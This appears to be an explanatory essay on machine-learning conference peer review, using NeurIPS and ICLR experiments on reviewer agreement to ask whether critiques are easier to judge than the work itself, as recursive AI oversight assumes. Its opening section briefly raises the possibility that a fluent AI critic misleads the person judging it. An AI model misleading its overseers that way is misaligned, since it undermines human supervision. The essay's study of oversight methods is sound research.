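# Judging critiques instead of work: evidence from conference peer review

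## How conference review works and what it means to judge a critique

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences, chiefly the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These conferences select papers through two layers of peer review. Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, read a submitted paper, score it and write a critique. An area chair then reads the critiques and recommends acceptance or rejection. Since reviewers judge papers and area chairs work largely from the reviews, researchers can use these conferences to study whether, in general, it is easier to judge a criticism of a piece of work than to judge the work itself.

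AI researchers ask this because people supervise AI systems partly by judging their output, which fails when the output is a proof or a body of code that no available expert can follow. One proposal, called recursive oversight, is to have a second AI system critique the work and a person judge the critique. If the critique is also too hard to judge, another system critiques it, and so on until the person reaches a claim they can settle. The proposal depends on each critique being easier to judge than what it criticises. This may hold because a critique usually concerns one place in the work, but it may fail because a fluent critic can mislead.

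### One paper's path through review

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text of a submission to nine pages and requires authors to leave out their names. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the conference uses the bids to assign papers.

Each reviewer writes a summary, a discussion of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and ideally three to five questions for the authors. The reviewer also scores quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Finally, the reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 5, which gives some indication of how carefully they checked the paper. A reviewer who picks 3, "fairly confident", states that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details, and only a reviewer who picks 5 states that they did.

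The authors can respond to each review in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters. This year, area chairs began sending an early note to guide the rebuttal. The authors may report new results but may not revise the paper. Reviewers and the area chair then question the authors, and afterwards continue the discussion in private. Reviewers whose opinion has changed should revise their reviews and explain why.

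The area chair closes the discussion with a meta-review, a written summary of the recommendation and the reasons for it. NeurIPS tells area chairs to focus on the comments more than the scores. It also tells them to judge the quality of a review for themselves instead of relying on the reviewer's stated confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review.

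Each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs. Their main job at this stage is calibration. Some judges are consistently harsher or more lenient than others (miscalibration), and a paper's acceptance should not depend on which kind it was assigned. Senior area chairs therefore go through borderline papers, papers with both good and bad reviews, and cases where an area chair disagrees with the reviewers. They take the hardest cases to the program chairs, who run the selection and make the final decisions.

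All this takes about three months. ICML (2026), which uses a very similar process, set deadlines of 28 January for papers, 12 March for reviews and 13 April for meta-reviews, with decisions on 30 April. Discussion between area chairs and reviewers ended on 12 April, one day before the meta-reviews were due.

According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. It had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 submissions per area chair, and accepted 5,290 papers (24.5%). Because of this growth, the program chairs had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, many of whom were new to the role.

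ICLR is close behind. In a retrospective on its review process, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 27.4% of all submissions and 39% of those that reached a decision, the difference being due to authors withdrawing some 5,000 papers. According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), the number of area chairs almost doubled in a year, from 823 to 1,634. In its submission policies for 2027, ICLR warned that researchers were using AI tools to generate far more papers than the conference could review. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions for 2027 at 60,000.

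Some reviewers now use AI, so recent data on "human" reviews need care. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an anonymous survey conducted after ICML 2026. Of the respondents whom the conference had forbidden to use large language models, 22.5% said they had used one anyway. ICML does not allow area chairs to use these tools at all.

### Three tasks under one name

"Judging a critique" can mean at least three things at a conference, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a paper proposes a new training algorithm and proves that it converges. One step of the proof replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, writing E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is valid if the random quantities X and Y are independent. Reviewer B objects that the algorithm computes both from the same batch of training data, so nothing guarantees their independence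 and the proof has a gap. Reviewers A and C like the paper, but neither has checked the proof.

The area chair might begin by asking whether Reviewer B wrote a good review. This judgment of a review's quality is an evaluation, as distinct from a review of a paper. At NeurIPS, reviews are supposed to be informative and substantiated, and area chairs send poor ones back for improvement. ICML area chairs rate the reviewers, though the conference expects the vast majority to "meet expectations". Reviewer B would do well on any such scale, because the review names the exact step that is wrong and explains why.

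The review would do equally well if its objection were false. For example, the algorithm might draw a fresh, independent batch for Y, as described in a line of the supplementary material that Reviewer B missed. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read that material. The review's main point would then be wrong, even though the review would still be specific, courteous and well argued.

It is also difficult to judge what a review leaves out. If the gap is real, Reviewers A and C missed the most important fact about the paper, and their reviews deserve a low mark. The area chair can see this only because Reviewer B found the gap. Otherwise the area chair would have to find it in the paper, which is the reviewers' job. Fully evaluating a review therefore includes judging the work, so it can't be easier than judging the work in every respect. A rater who doesn't judge the work can still assess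 the review's tone, detail and apparent care.

Evaluating reviews also takes a lot of work. ICLR had more than 75,000 reviews and concluded that human judgment alone could not consistently identify the bad ones. It ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-written.

A second task is to decide whether to accept the paper based on its reviews. Here the area chair has two favourable reviews, one serious objection and a rebuttal. Judging the objection doesn't settle the decision, because the experiments may be convincing without the theorem, or the paper may be too close to earlier work even if the objection is mistaken. The area chair can also use indirect signs. ICML lets area chairs give a review less weight if the authors answer it reasonably and the reviewer does not adequately respond. The rule is sensible for busy area chairs,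 but it means they treat the reviewer's silence as evidence about the proof.

But area chairs use more than the reviews to decide. NeurIPS expects them to know each paper well enough to argue about its technical content. They also see several reviews and a rebuttal, while a reviewer writing a first review has only the paper. If area chairs judged better than reviewers, it might be because they had more information or had read the paper themselves, not because critiques are easier to judge than papers.

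The remaining task, deciding whether one particular objection is true, is the narrowest. For example, the question might be whether the algorithm draws X and Y from the same batch. Somebody who understands the notation can look it up, and the answer doesn't depend on taste or on what else is in the paper.

Even here, whether an objection is true is a separate question from whether it matters. If Reviewer B had complained of a missing baseline (a comparison with an established method), anyone could confirm from the paper's results that it was missing, but it would take an expert to judge whether it mattered. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) has area chairs sort objections by importance. A potentially incorrect proof or an important missing baseline counts as critical, but a request for an experiment that the area chair thinks irrelevant does not.

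Experts can agree on the facts about a flaw and still disagree about how serious it is. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it, unless it had a fatal flaw. The example they gave authors was an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed. They rejected four papers for fatal flaws. The committees disagreed about whether flaws in two other papers were fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together.

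Evidence about one of these tasks may not carry over to the others. Raters might agree closely on which reviews are good because they all reward detail, yet be unable to tell reliably whether an objection is true. People might check individual objections well and still make bad decisions about papers, since a decision also depends on flaws that nobody raised. Recursive oversight depends most on checking individual objections, which is the job of the person at the bottom of the chain. But someone must also turn the settled objections into a verdict on the work, much as an area chair decides on a paper. Conferences routinely record ratings of reviewers and decisions about papers, but they have no routine step in which someone rules on each objection and records the ruling.

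### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much independent judges of the same thing agree. Validity is how closely their judgments track what they are meant to measure, such as whether an objection is correct. Reliability can easily be high while validity is low, because judges can share the same mistake.

Suppose Reviewer B's objection is false because of that line in the supplementary material. Four judges read the review, find it exact and convincing, and declare the objection true without opening the supplementary material. They agree perfectly, and all of them are wrong. Four other judges do open the supplementary material. Three see that the objection fails, and the fourth misreads the line and upholds it. Only three of the six possible pairs of judges on this second panel agree, so its agreement is 50%, although 75% of its judgments are correct. Comparing the panels by agreement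 alone would favor the first, even though the second is more accurate.

Low agreement between two judges limits how accurate they can be on average, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. If two judges rule on many yes-or-no objections and agree on a share A of them, exactly one judge is right in each disagreement, and both are right or both are wrong in each agreement. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. If they agree half the time, it lies between 25% and 75%. If they always agree, it can be anything from 0 to 100%.

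The ceiling applies only where a right answer exists. Two area chairs may disagree about a paper because one values novelty and the other values rigour, and neither is necessarily wrong. This is one reason low agreement about papers is hard to interpret, and low agreement about whether a proof has a gap would be more worrying.

Real committees have agreed on decisions that were wrong, or at least that other competent people rejected. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Committee members discuss a paper before deciding, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes. When the organisers asked area chairs and senior area chairs about papers on which the two committees disagreed, they found that some disagreements arose because only one committee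 had noticed a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work.

According to NeurIPS, its 2025 conference also rejected some highly rated papers because area chairs presented evidence of serious problems that the reviewers had missed. The reviewers in these cases seem to have agreed without being right. But the problems surfaced after the rebuttal, so the authors had no chance to answer, and a few of the area chairs may have been wrong.

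Scores can also converge for reasons that have little to do with the paper. The same program chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end the back-and-forth with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. A researcher who had only the final scores would count some of these higher scores as agreement.

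## Duplicated reviews: how consistently papers are judged

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how reliably people judge papers by sending some submissions to two committees that worked separately. Both times, the committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. These results provide a baseline for asking whether people judge critiques more reliably than papers.

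### The two experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and formed two committees, splitting the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand so that each committee had experts in every field. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole process twice, including two rebuttals, and the conference accepted it if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the other 166, or 25.9%. This was close to what people expected. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was about 30%.

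By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs that year, repeated the experiment on 882 papers. They drew a separate pair of committees for each paper, and each committee had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees didn't know about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates and may have favoured them slightly. Authors knew in 2021 because they had two sets of reviews to answer. This time the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%.

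| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |

The difference between the two years is too small to mean much, because sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way for 2014 and three for 2021. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that growth made decisions either more or less arbitrary.

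### What chance would produce

Whether 23% is a lot depends on how often two committees would disagree if they chose papers at random. If each independently accepted a share p of the papers, the first would accept a paper and the second reject it with probability p(1 − p). The reverse would be equally likely, so they would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the papers. In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, an average of 22.7%. At that rate, random decisions would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers.

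The real committees therefore disagreed about two-thirds as often as lotteries would have, a 35% improvement on chance, compared with 31% in 2014. This improvement is essentially Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Raw percentages can be very misleading, because two committees that each accepted 1% of submissions by lottery would disagree on only 2% of all submissions.

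Committees that agree on 77% of papers can still disagree about half of the accepted ones, because most of their agreement is about rejections. The two committees of 2021 made 401 acceptances in total, two for each of the 99 papers that both accepted and one for each of the 203 papers that only one accepted. So 203 of the 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, went to papers that the other committee had rejected. With lotteries, that share would have been 77.3%. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee, compared with 22.7% with lotteries.

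Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. They used the area chairs' notes on which recommendations could move up or down a category. Most accepted papers are posters. The highest categories are orals and spotlights, the few papers that the conference selects for talks or special attention.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of acceptances the other committee would reject | The same by chance |
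|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except posters marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| As in 2021 | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Also rejections marked as movable up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees hardly agreed more than chance would predict on which papers should be orals or spotlights. One chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Area chairs also consider how broad an audience a paper will interest when they make these choices, and that judgment may be more a matter of taste than the decision to accept a paper.

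A smaller experiment at an algorithms conference found the same pattern. In 2018 Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, had two committees of 12 people review all 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms. Bast reports in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the committees' lists of accepted papers overlapped by 58%, or about seven papers out of twelve. One committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17, and neither considered accepting any paper that the other had clearly rejected. But of the nine papers that one committee found clearly acceptable, the other rejected four. Reviewers seem to recognise weak papers fairly reliably but to disagree much more about which of the rest are best.

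### How the count affects the result

To get the 23.0%, Beygelzimer and colleagues counted as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, although neither committee had made a decision on them. Leaving these papers out gives 203 split decisions on 764 papers, or 26.6%. This is a recalculation from the published counts that the organisers do not make. The disagreement rate expected by chance also rises, to 38.7%, so the improvement on chance falls only from 35% to 31%. The share of acceptances that the other committee rejected stays at 50.6%, because neither committee accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

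The right figure is probably closer to 23.0% than to 26.6%. Authors were more likely to withdraw papers with bad reviews, and two committees would have agreed to reject most of those. Only four papers dropped out in 2014, so that year's figure presumably includes many weak papers of the kind that authors withdrew in 2021.

A more generous count puts disagreement at 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues treated a split decision as an agreement if the area chair who accepted the paper as a poster had marked that they wouldn't mind rejecting it, or if the one who rejected it had marked that they wouldn't mind accepting it. This removes about 60 of the 203 splits. It fits with a later survey, where area chairs and senior area chairs described the paper as borderline in almost half of their responses. The 16.0% shouldn't be compared with the 35.1% expected by chance, because random decisions would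 also agree more often under the looser rule. The figure is also approximate, because some area chairs changed a decision without updating the mark.

Authors may have caused some of the disagreement. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed rebuttal only to the more favourable set of reviews, and for 50 papers they answered only that set. Two of those papers were accepted, so they can account for very few of the disagreements between committees. Smaller differences in the effort authors put into their two rebuttals could have affected more papers, and might help to explain why the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others.

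No machine learning conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. *APRES* (2026), a paper about an AI system that revises and evaluates papers, still uses 23% and 25.9% as its human benchmarks. The large randomised trial at ICML 2026 that Dudík describes compared two rules on reviewers' use of language models, not two committees. The choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. Without a newer comparison of committees, it is unclear whether two of them would agree more or less often now than in 2021.

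### How much of a score reviewers share

A committee's decision combines several reviews, a rebuttal and a discussion. If one person rates a review, the fair comparison is with one reviewer's score. Cortes and Lawrence provide an estimate for this, using about 6,000 scores from 2014. Their model divides each score into three parts:

score = f + b + e

Here f is the part of the score common to all of a paper's reviewers, b is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and e is the remainder, the reviewer's particular view of this paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Program chairs can correct for b, and f then accounts for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the remaining variance. Cortes and Lawrence call f objective and e subjective, and conclude that about half of the variation in scores is subjective opinion.

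The model measures reliability, so it can't really support those names. A reviewer's taste would end up in e, but so would a misread proof. If every reviewer of a paper made the same mistake, it would end up in f.

Reviewers may also share less than half of the variance in their scores. A committee averages about three scores per paper, which cancels out some of the differences between individual reviewers. If the model were right, the averages from two committees would correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and similar in 2021. A correlation of 0.55 implies that reviewers on different committees share only about 30% of the variance in a single score. Cortes and Lawrence don't make this calculation and instead compare the 0.55 directly with the 50%. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each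 other, so that f includes some agreement that a second committee wouldn't have reached.

Cortes and Lawrence's simulation of the conference supports the same conclusion. With three reviewers per paper and 50% subjectivity, it predicts that about 63% of the papers accepted by one committee would also be accepted by the other. The experiment found about 50%. Because the sample was small, Cortes and Lawrence put the true figure between 38% and 64%, so the prediction is just inside the range. In the simulation, adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

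### Scores and later citations

To check whether the scores were valid as well as reliable, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) repeated the comparison with almost ten years of citations and still found very little correlation among accepted papers.

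Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. This agrees with the pattern in the duplicated reviews, though part of the contrast may be a statistical artifact. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation with scores tends to shrink when the scores hardly vary.

Later results vary by conference. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.10 for accepted papers at NeurIPS 2023, and somewhat higher correlations at most other venues. In a sample of ICLR papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found correlations of 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, well above the 0.17 and 0.22 that an earlier study found for ICLR 2020. So reviewers can sometimes tell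 which good papers will be influential. But *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers ICLR from 2017 to 2025, found no relation between scores and a measure of how much a paper disrupted later research.

Citations are a poor test of whether a reviewer was right, because a flawed paper that introduces a useful dataset may attract thousands, while a correct proof of a minor theorem may attract few. Clear writing probably also increases citations. In the 2014 data, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did (0.25), and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to cite.

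### Error, or no single right answer

If reviewers disagree because they lack time or expertise, people who know the papers thoroughly should agree much more. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 tested something close to this by asking everyone who had submitted more than one paper to rank their own papers by scientific contribution (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*). When two co-authors both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time.

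Coin tosses would produce 50% disagreement on such pairs. Co-authors therefore disagreed about two-thirds as often as chance would predict, and so did the two NeurIPS committees. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that papers have a "true quality" that reviewers try to measure, since a paper's authors ought to know it if it existed.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Only about a third of those asked gave rankings. Co-authors may know different things about their joint work, and each may prefer the paper they contributed more to. They may also have good information that reviewers lack. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) found that, at ICML 2023, the papers authors ranked first among their own submissions received twice as many citations over the next 16 months as the ones they ranked last. The authors' rankings predicted citations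 better than the reviewers' scores did. Among accepted papers, much of the rankings' advantage over reviewers' scores comes from a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first and its reviewers had scored lower than the authors' other submissions. Among rejected papers, the advantage is clear. So there is something to know about a paper's merit, at least as far as citations measure it, even if co-authors often disagree.

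A conference also makes disagreement look worse by forcing a yes-or-no decision. Lawrence points out that paper quality is continuous and that the cutoff for acceptance often falls where papers are most crowded, so two committees with almost the same opinion of a paper can easily make opposite decisions. Lawrence also thinks inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, because a good paper that one committee rejects by bad luck may well succeed elsewhere, but not if every committee shares the same prejudice. The same worry applies to AI reviewers. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, found that their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

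Some of the disagreement at NeurIPS was nonetheless plain error, as when only one of two committees noticed an incorrect proof. Reviewers are also unreliable at noticing ethical problems. Of the 882 duplicated papers in 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. But nobody has established how many of the 203 split decisions came from missed facts, how many from different values and how many from borderline papers.

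This makes agreement about papers an awkward baseline for agreement about critiques. If people agree more about individual objections than about papers, part of the reason may be that whether an objection is right is a better-defined question. A fairer test would be to ask two groups the same factual question, such as whether the proof is valid, and give only one group the critique.

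## Ratings of reviews: do judges of reviews agree more than judges of papers?

People who rate reviews seem to agree about as much as people who rate papers, or perhaps slightly less. The main evidence comes from *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, in which Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) had thousands of people evaluate reviews at NeurIPS 2022 and compared the results with similar figures for papers. Some older studies at medical journals found much higher agreement, but mostly among a few raters who scored features that are easy to see.

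### How the NeurIPS 2022 study worked

The 7,740 evaluators were unpaid volunteers from four groups.

| Evaluators | Number | What they evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Area chairs | 493 | Reviews of one paper they oversaw |
| Reviewers | 2,395 | Other people's reviews of one paper they had reviewed |
| Authors | 3,429 | All reviews of up to two of their own papers |
| External reviewers | 1,423 | All reviews of one paper they had not handled |

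The external reviewers were reviewers and area chairs from the same conference whose own publications resembled the paper. Together, the evaluators completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews, or about 2.5 per review. They did so after the authors had seen the reviews but before the conference announced its decisions. The figures on agreement exclude the study's randomised trial with padded reviews.

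Every evaluator received the paper along with the review, and about 82% of them already knew the paper as its area chair, reviewer or author. The study therefore can't show how well people judge a critique when the work is too difficult for them to evaluate, as it would be in recursive oversight.

An earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), includes the full questionnaire. Evaluators gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the review could apply to any paper, 4 that it was acceptable but unremarkable, and 7 that it helped the authors improve the paper substantially or added information crucial to the decision. Evaluators also rated, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed with four statements: that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its claims well and gave constructive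 feedback.

The questionnaire mentions whether a review's objections are correct only in its notes on the statement about supporting claims. According to those notes, objective arguments should be correct and grounded in the paper, and subjective arguments should come with reasons. A mark on this statement thus combines whether the objections are true with how well the reviewer argued for them, and the overall score adds coverage, tone and usefulness. In the earlier example of the disputed proof, these evaluators would have been judging whether Reviewer B wrote a good review, not whether the proof has a gap.

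### Disagreement about which review is better

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, both rate two reviews, A and B. Ana gives A a 4 and B a 6. If Ben gives A a 3 and B a 4, the evaluators agree because both prefer B, although Ben is harsher. If Ben gives A a 5 and B a 4, they disagree. If Ben gives both a 4, Goldberg and colleagues leave the comparison out. Evaluators who scored at random would disagree on half of the remaining comparisons.

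The real evaluators disagreed on 28% to 32% of the comparisons, depending on whether the comparison used the overall score or one of the four criteria. There were 25,346 comparisons of overall scores and between 18,000 and 20,000 for each criterion.

Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) applied the same measure to papers in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. When two reviewers had scored the same two papers, they disagreed about which was better 25% to 30% of the time.

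This difference is too small to show that papers are easier to judge. Few pairs of reviewers share two papers, so Shah and colleagues had only 513 to 572 comparisons for each criterion. That gives a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, and probably more, because the same reviewer can appear in several comparisons. Ties are unlikely to have favoured either side, since they made up 37% to 40% of pairs of criterion scores for reviews and 35% to 40% for papers. The disagreement rates for reviews are also close to co-authors' 32% disagreement rate about their joint papers in 2021.

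One might have expected evaluators to agree more than the 2016 reviewers did. Most evaluators rated reviews of only one paper, so they were nearly always comparing reviews of the same work, whereas the 2016 reviewers had to compare different papers, perhaps on unrelated problems. But two reviews of the same paper may be more alike than two papers.

Goldberg and colleagues don't report disagreement separately for each group of evaluators. Authors made up 44% of the evaluators, and they favour reviews that recommend acceptance. An author and an area chair may therefore disagree more than two area chairs would, and two co-authors may agree partly because they both want their paper accepted.

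### The reliability of a single rating

Comparing pairs hides differences in leniency. Ben could score every review two points lower than Ana and still agree with her about which is better. To measure leniency, Goldberg and colleagues used the model that Cortes and Lawrence had fitted to the scores of papers in 2014, score = f + b + e. Here f is what all evaluators of a review share, b is an evaluator's leniency and e is their particular view of the review. The variance of f was 0.581. The other variances, as multiples of it, were:

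| Part of the score | Reviews, 2022 | Papers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency (b): area chairs | 0.458 | |
| Leniency (b): reviewers | 0.432 | 0.19 |
| Leniency (b): external reviewers | 0.441 | |
| Leniency (b): authors | 0.780 | |
| Particular view (e) | 1.467 | 0.99 |

Goldberg and colleagues give the last figure for papers as 1.01, but Cortes and Lawrence's variances imply 0.99. Relative to f, leniency varied more than twice as much among people evaluating reviews as among people reviewing papers, and about four times as much among authors. Goldberg and colleagues conclude more cautiously that miscalibration may be at least as high for reviews as for papers.

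These variances also determine how reliable one person's rating is, although Goldberg and colleagues don't calculate it. Reliability here is the share of the variance that comes from f. It is also the correlation one would expect between two people's scores for the same thing. For an area chair's evaluation of a review, it is

1/(1 + 0.458 + 1.467) ≈ 0.34

and for a reviewer's score of a paper, it is

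1/(1 + 0.19 + 0.99) ≈ 0.46.

Averaging three people's scores cuts the variances of b and e to a third. This raises reliability to 1/(1 + 1.925/3), or about 0.61, for reviews and to about 0.72 for papers. A conference would need about five evaluations of a review to match the reliability of three reviews of a paper. Conferences collect several reviews of each paper but usually have only one area chair judge those reviews.

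If a conference could remove leniency, one rating would have a reliability of 1/(1 + 1.467), or 0.41, for reviews and 0.50 for papers. These figures apply to the comparisons of pairs, because an evaluator's leniency cancels out when the same evaluator scores both reviews. If scores were normally distributed and never tied, a reliability of r would produce disagreement on a share arccos(r)/π of the pairs, which is 37% for reviews and 33% for papers. The observed rates are lower, presumably because leaving out ties removes many of the closest calls. But the predicted gap fits the observed one (28–32% for reviews and 25–30% for papers), so the two methods are consistent.

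The model may overstate how much evaluators differ in leniency. In 2014 most reviewers scored four papers, and one who scored all four low was probably a harsh reviewer. In 2022 most evaluators rated only the reviews of a single paper. If an area chair disliked all of those reviews, this would tend to count as harshness in the model, even if the same area chair would have liked the reviews of another paper. This affects the split of noise between b and e more than the total, so it makes little difference to the reliability of 0.34.

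The model also cannot detect leniency that everyone shares, because reviewers who all inflate their scores equally look perfectly calibrated in it. In 2016 the conference told reviewers to reserve scores of 3 or more for the top 30% of papers, but Shah and colleagues found that nearly 60% of scores were that high.

### Turning criteria into an overall score

Two evaluators can agree about a review's strengths and weaknesses and still give it different overall scores. For example, Ana and Ben might both find a review well supported but unhelpful to the authors, yet Ana might score it higher because she cares more about support and Ben cares more about helpfulness.

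Goldberg and colleagues measured how differently people weigh criteria when rating reviews, using a method that Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) had developed for papers in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*. Noothigattu and colleagues gave the example of a very novel paper that a few reviewers reject because they value extensive experiments far more than the rest of the field does. The method finds the single rule for converting criterion scores into overall scores that best fits everyone's scores, provided that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. The average distance between people's actual overall scores and those the rule gives indicates how differently they weigh the criteria.

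The average distance was about 0.45 points for reviews, on a seven-point scale, and 0.40 points for papers, after Goldberg and colleagues converted the ten-point scale for papers to seven points. This is their best-matched comparison, because the figure for papers comes from 33,371 reviews at the same conference in the same year. The difference of 0.05 points is too small to matter much.

Separate rules for each group of evaluators predicted new scores slightly worse than the common rule did, with an average error of 0.465 compared with 0.457. The differences in how evaluators weigh the criteria therefore seem to be between individuals rather than between authors, reviewers and area chairs as groups.

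The distance also includes anything that affects the overall score but isn't among the criteria. An evaluator might give a review an extra point for spotting an error that everyone else missed. The method would count that point as subjectivity, although it may be the best-justified part of the score. The criteria for papers were different (soundness, presentation and contribution), and they may have left out more of what mattered than the criteria for reviews did, or less.

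### Whether the comparison is fair

Reliability depends on the things being judged as well as on the judges, because even excellent judges will often disagree about which of two nearly equal reviews is better. When Shah and colleagues removed the bottom 70% of papers by average score, reviewers agreed about which of two remaining papers was better hardly more often than chance. This was because the remaining papers were closer in quality, not because the reviewers were worse. If reviews differ less in quality than papers do, evaluations of reviews would be less reliable even if evaluators were just as good at their job.

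The fitted variances suggest that this isn't the explanation. Shrinking the ten-point scale of 2014 to seven points multiplies its variances by (6/9)², which allows a direct comparison. The review figures use the leniency of area chairs.

| Variance on a seven-point scale | Papers, 2014 | Reviews, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all judges (f) | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Leniency (b) | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Particular view (e) | 0.56 | 0.85 |

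This calculation, which again isn't in the original papers, suggests that the variation judges agreed on was about as large among reviews as among papers, and that evaluations of reviews were less reliable because evaluators differed more from one another. But it assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which is doubtful. Many labels on the 2014 scale described how strongly the reviewer would argue for accepting or rejecting the paper, while the 2022 labels described how good and helpful a review was.

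A more serious problem is that the figure for papers may be too high. The correlation between the two 2014 committees suggests that, once leniency is removed, reviewers on different committees may share closer to 30% than 50% of the variance in a single score. The equivalent figure for reviews is 41%, so by this standard evaluations of reviews would be more reliable than reviews of papers.

However, the 41% may be too high for the same reason. Evaluators who had worked on the same paper may have read each other's comments about it, and they may also share a mistaken idea of what makes a review good. The external reviewers hadn't handled the paper, so their agreement with the other evaluators would be a useful check, but Goldberg and colleagues don't report it. We therefore can't tell from these data which kind of judgment is slightly more reliable, but rating reviews is unlikely to be much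 more reliable than rating papers, at least when people rate reviews as these volunteers did.

The age of the figures for papers, which come from 2014 and 2016, probably matters less, because Beygelzimer and colleagues found that committees in 2021 disagreed about as often as those in 2014. Shah and colleagues measured disagreement in 2016 using scores from after the rebuttal and discussion, which could have brought reviewers closer together, but by then scores had changed in only 1,193 of the 12,154 reviews submitted before the rebuttal.

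The effect of the evaluators' motives is harder to judge. They knew they were taking part in a study, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that evaluators might make more effort if the ratings counted, for example towards reviewer awards. Volunteers may already be more conscientious than average, though, and Goldberg and colleagues also warn that higher stakes could encourage dishonest ratings.

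### Why some medical journals found higher agreement

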